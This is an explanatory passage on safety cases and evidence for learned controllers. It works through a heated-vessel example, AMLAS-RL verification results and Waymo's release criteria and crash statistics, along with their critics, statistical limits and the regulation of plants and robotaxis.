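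Engineers often set out this kind of argument in a safety case, which divides one main claim into smaller, testable claims. In *Building a credible case for safety*, Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe Waymo's safety case as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how the company determines that its vehicles are safe enough to drive without a human driver.

### A safety case for the heated vessel

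Suppose a plant's owner wants a policy to set the steam valve on the heated vessel described earlier. The main claim is that the vessel will burst no more than once in 100,000 years. It depends on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and its fallback together cause at most one dangerous pressure rise a year | Simulator tests with faults added, months of giving advice only, supervised running | A condition missing from the simulator |
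| The PID loop can recover whenever it takes over | Calculated switching point, repeated switches on the real vessel | A slow valve, or a frozen sensor that both controllers use |
| The alarm response fails at most one time in 10, and the SIS and relief valve one time in 100 each | Operator drills, regular tests, inspections | A fault that the tests don't reveal |
| These layers share no cause of failure | Drawings, then a check of the installed sensors, valves and power supplies | Material that plugs both a sensor and the relief valve |
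| The other four claims remain true after changes | A retest for each new policy or piece of equipment | An update that nobody recorded |

With these figures, the earlier risk calculation gives one accident in 100,000 years. The main claim is true only if all five smaller claims are true, so the owner can't be more confident in it than in the least certain of them. An owner who is 95% sure of four claims and 60% sure of the fifth can be at most 60% sure of the main claim, or about 49% sure if the doubts are unrelated.

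The first claim is usually the weakest. Nobody can test a neural network in every state the plant might reach, whereas a technician can test a shutdown valve in the one movement it has to make. The owner can look for more evidence or make the case depend less on that claim. For example, another independent shutdown that fails one time in ten would make up for a policy that causes ten times as many demands as expected, although demands that frequent also require the different calculation described earlier.

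### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

A safety case is more useful if engineers start it before the controller is finished, while they can still change the design if evidence is missing. With AMLAS, a method from the University of York, engineers write part of the safety argument at each stage of building a machine-learning component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Its example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods while avoiding an obstacle and several zones that could damage its load.

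In the first step, **scoping**, the team describes the vehicle and its surroundings and decides which safety requirements the learned component must meet. The vehicle has to reach its destination before its energy runs out on at least 60% of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide on no more than 10% of trips.

In the second stage, **safety requirements**, the team restates these aims in terms the machine-learning engineers can use. For an image classifier, "notice pedestrians" might become a permitted error rate. The policy in this example controls all of the vehicle's movement, so the requirements can stay as they are. But the team marks the two that conflict with reaching the goal quickly, because a policy trained with a badly chosen reward is most likely to violate those.

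**Data management** works differently in reinforcement learning because the simulator produces the data as the policy acts, so there is no fixed set of examples. The team therefore has to check that simulated sensor readings resemble real ones, that the simulated physics is accurate, and that training covers the full range of conditions in sensible proportions. It then writes plans for training and for the developers' own tests. A separate team writes the verification plan and doesn't show it to the developers, who might otherwise build a policy that passes only the tests in it.

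**Model learning** is the fourth stage, in which the developers choose a reward, train the policy and test it. Imrie and colleagues used an actor and a critic, as the Cusco team did for its water tank. They set a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

For **verification**, the next step, the separate team ran 500 ordinary trips and 250 that started close to the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trips to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle, which software could check against the requirements.

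| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 | At most 10% |
| Developers' tests | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Ordinary trips | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Probability model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the data stage. The policy never reached **deployment**, the sixth stage, in which the team installs it in the complete system and tests realistic missions. The team would also log the sequence of states before each failure, because the decision that caused the failure may have come many steps earlier. The log might show that the policy needs a shield.

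The passing results are also weaker than they look. The 60.2% success rate comes from 1,000 trips, which gives a margin of about 3 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be below 60%. The 20-step limit should apply to every trip, but the team compared it with the average, and many trips can exceed 20 steps even when the average is 16. The formulas printed for the probability model also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As written, they require a collision on at least 60% of trips. The reported results make sense only with the correct codes, so this is probably a slip in the paper, but in a real project such a slip could lead to a dangerous controller being approved. Outsiders can find these weaknesses because Imrie and colleagues published each requirement alongside its test.

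### Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria

Waymo evaluates its whole driving system, however it trained the parts. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that the company considers before it approves a release:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
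| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test, and the risk from any that haven't |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
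| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and vehicles that need retrieval |
| Rules of the road | Scenario tests and expected rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often engineers discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
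| Risk management | Whether staff resolve remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring after release, with the power to suspend service |

The expert responsible for each method reports on the release. A committee of senior leaders combines the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also decides which cities get the release, how quickly it spreads through the fleet, and how many miles the fleet may drive. A cap on miles limits the harm an undiscovered fault can do.

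No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases in the past. This lets the board use judgement but makes the decision harder to check, especially because Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets. They want the industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks first. Without numerical targets, an outsider can't tell whether a release passed easily or barely. The experts, the committee, the board and the safety case's internal reviewers all work for Waymo.

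According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies this analysis to safety-relevant software updates as well as to new cities and vehicles. Pre-release checks evidently missed the school-bus fault, which reached the fleet a few months after Favarò and colleagues' paper appeared. Monitoring after release is meant to catch such mistakes, but it can do so only after the public has faced the risk.

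### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose a learned controller has run for four years without causing a dangerous demand. If such events happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rate × years). The highest rate still reasonably consistent with the record, known as the 95% upper bound, is the one that would produce so clean a record only 5% of the time:

e^(−rate × 4) = 0.05, so rate = 3.0 ÷ 4 = 0.75 a year

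As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the length of the clean record.

| Clean record | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 35 days, the length of the first Yokkaichi run | About 31 events a year |
| 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| 30 years | 0.1 a year |

Four years without a demand would therefore support the heated vessel's claim of at most one demand a year, but a claim of at most one in ten years would need 30 years without a demand. Ten plants running for three years each could also provide that evidence, but only if they used the same policy on similar equipment in similar conditions.

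The calculation also assumes that somebody notices and records every event, a condition that Yokkaichi's published record may not meet.

Deaths on the road are much rarer per mile than plant trips are per year. The US rate was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does better, it would have to drive

3.0 ÷ 0.0000000119 = about 250 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, gave 275 million miles, based on an older rate of 1.09. The target also moves as human driving gets safer. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), the rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, which raises the requirement to about 272 million miles.

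Any death increases the distance a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety. With two deaths, a fleet needs about 530 million miles to show that its rate is below 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a rate of 1.09 would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure that rate to within 20%, and about 96 people would die during those miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before a company offers rides to the public. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would take 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate their fatality rate to within 20%. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the figure silly because a large commercial fleet could drive the same distance in years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied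 that a large fleet's record can show only afterwards that it was safe, whereas a regulator has to decide beforehand whether to allow the fleet.

### What a software update does to the record

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every eight weeks, so each version drives 40 million miles. If nobody dies while a version is in use, the upper bound on its death rate is 3 ÷ 40 million, or 7.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than six times the human rate. The fleet could go years without a death and still never drive enough miles on one version to prove that version safe by this method.

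Strigini and his colleagues calculate how much driving after an update should add to the confidence that engineers already had. An update that changes only the screen in the back seat is no reason to discard the miles driven before it, but after one that changes how the car predicts other drivers, those miles should not count in full.

Suppose a new version is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. If earlier tests leave a 10% chance that it is bad, 40 million miles without a death reduce that chance to about 2%. If earlier tests leave a 50% chance, the same miles reduce it only to 14%. The road record is identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the evidence collected before release.

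This is a good reason to introduce an update gradually. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation on a small scale justifies operation on a slightly larger scale. They regard the practice as inevitable and propose a way to limit the risk at each step. Waymo takes a similar approach with its mileage caps and phased releases.

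A plant can avoid most of this problem by freezing its policy. When a cooling agent retrains every day, like the one in the Trane trials, its record provides little evidence about the current policy unless a fixed safety filter or shutdown system provides most of the protection.

### Does Waymo crash less often than people do?

Waymo has far more evidence about injuries than about deaths. In results announced in September, Waymo (2026) compares 271.3 million driverless miles, driven in five areas through June 2026, with human driving in the same places.

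| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car, or in the human driver's car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's figures come from the crash reports it must send to NHTSA, and they include crashes that others caused. The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would fall only to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

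The bottom row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same number of miles. Three is a small number, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. Even if Waymo's true average over that many miles were nearly nine crashes, it would be about 85% below the human figure.

The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes account for nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo's software can't prevent all of them, since it doesn't control the car behind.

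The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did its own study of crashes from 2021 to 2024, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). After removing duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report, IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco they had only 35% fewer crashes per mile, and in Austin they had 4% more, though over few miles. The study is older and smaller than Waymo's, covering about 50 million driverless miles, but it supports the main result on injuries.

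IIHS couldn't do the same for Waymo's competitors. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily.

### What the critics object to

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that several researchers weren't convinced that robotaxis are safer. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan noted that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo partly accounts for this by excluding freeways from the figures for human drivers. But comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same area of a city doesn't fully match the roads or the time of day, and Waymo acknowledges that it lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

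Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, noted that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody inside to be hurt. This probably explains some of the reduction in injuries. It can't explain the 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians, or the similar reduction in crashes that open an airbag, since Waymo's airbags open whether or not the car has passengers.

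Koopman also said that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo's comparison combines every software version since the driverless service began, so it can't show that the next version will perform as well as past ones.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven at the time by the two deaths in crashes that involved its cars. That gives one death per 64 million miles, which is worse than the US average of about one per 80 million. However, two deaths are consistent with any rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, a range that extends well below and well above the US average. The comparison also counts a death fully against Waymo even if several vehicles were involved, while the national rate spreads each death over the miles of all vehicles. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw a conclusion about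 deaths alone. Koopman estimates that it will need about 2 billion miles.

Another question is which human drivers a robotaxi should have to beat. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers overall, including those who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This can show whether replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but a careful, sober driver is a harder standard. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

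### How a safer fleet can need repeated recalls

A fleet can have a low crash rate overall and still be recalled for one kind of mistake. A car that passes a school bus's stop arm without touching anyone breaks the law and endangers children, but it adds nothing to the crash count. Neither does a car that delays an ambulance during a blackout. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so it would not have included a crash in any of the closed freeway lanes its cars entered.

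Even a mistake that injured people could barely change the average. Suppose the school-bus fault had caused one serious injury over the 271 million miles. Waymo's total would have risen from three to four, against 58 expected for human drivers, which would still have been a 93% reduction. But one group of children would have faced a new danger that engineers knew how to remove.

Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident, because people won't accept an obvious danger to schoolchildren in exchange for a better average. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, objects that judging this way ignores how often each kind of event happens. The article is more convincing on whether Waymo's driving on city streets has reduced injuries so far, but Koopman's view is more relevant to whether Waymo should fix the school-bus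 fault before its cars drive near schools again. Waymo's own criteria treat traffic violations and improper stops separately from expected crashes, which suggests that the company doesn't consider a low crash rate enough either.

### Who approves a controller in a plant?

The plant's owner usually decides whether a learned controller may take charge. US workplace safety rules require owners of highly hazardous processes to analyse the dangers and review changes before making them, but no federal agency approves each new controller. In Britain, the most hazardous sites must also send regulators a safety report, and the regulators can stop an operation if its safeguards are seriously deficient. They examine the site's protection against major accidents but don't certify individual neural networks.

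The owner can judge the shutdown system against IEC 61511 and, in Japan, the AI against the government guideline. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The document advises owners to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear benefit, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. The advice isn't binding and sets no failure rates.

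ISO and IEC have begun to connect AI with functional safety, the field that covers shutdown systems. Their technical report TR 5469, published in 2024, classifies uses of AI by their relation to a safety function. A learned controller with a separate safety instrumented system is outside the safety function, but it can still affect how often that system has to act. The report is guidance, and the committee responsible has been working on a more detailed specification, TS 22440.

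The EU's AI Act will add legal duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and AI in some regulated products. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. A learned controller that only saves steam might therefore not qualify, depending on what would happen if it failed. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

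### Who approves a driverless car?

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no driving test for software. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles beforehand, but it can investigate them afterwards and require a recall if it finds a safety defect.

California also requires prior approval. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A passenger service needs a further permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. A company therefore needs approval to operate but not for every software release.

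The European Union requires approval of the vehicle type, including its driving system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended those rules in March 2026 and added requirements for automated parking. National approval authorities, or technical services working for them, assess the system against the regulation.

The United Nations has written rules for both approaches, and its vehicle standards forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One text is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation. Countries such as the United States can adapt it to their own systems, and it has no force there until they do.

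The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, had been adopted but was not yet in force in early December 2026. The UN sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, it becomes law after six months, around 30 January 2027 at the earliest. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars with a driver ready to take over, already applies.

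Both new texts require a safety case. The US law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the texts do not set a single pass mark for performance. The manufacturer also needs an audited system for managing safety from development to monitoring on the road. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft's central requirement is that the system must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard sounds stricter than Waymo's comparison with all drivers, but someone still has to turn it into numbers.

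Engineers have voluntary standards for parts of that case. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) cites ISO 26262 on equipment and software faults, ISO 21448 on hazards in a car that is working as designed, and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles.

| Setting | Who must agree before use | What authorities can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
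| US plant | The owner | Inspect, fine, order corrections |
| High-hazard British plant | The owner, with regulators assessing the safety report | Prohibit operation |
| US vehicle, federal rules | The manufacturer | Investigate, require a recall |
| California robotaxi service | Two state agencies, through permits | Suspend or restrict permits |
| EU driverless vehicle | A national approval authority | Restrict or withdraw approval |

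Self-certification lets a company release a good correction without waiting for an official to review it. But nobody outside the company has to see the evidence before release, and a regulator may learn of a fault only from crashes and violations. Prior approval requires an outside review before the first public trip. Its value depends on whether the reviewers can understand the evidence, and a review of one version becomes less informative after several updates. The UN rules partly address this by requiring authorities to audit the company's safety management as well as the vehicle.

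Waymo's experience in California suggests that approval may matter most after something goes wrong. State permits didn't keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes, but they let the state ban them from freeways until the company shows that its corrections work. In a federal recall, by contrast, the company chooses the remedy, and its cars can stay on the road while NHTSA examines whether that remedy was adequate, as happened in the school bus recall.
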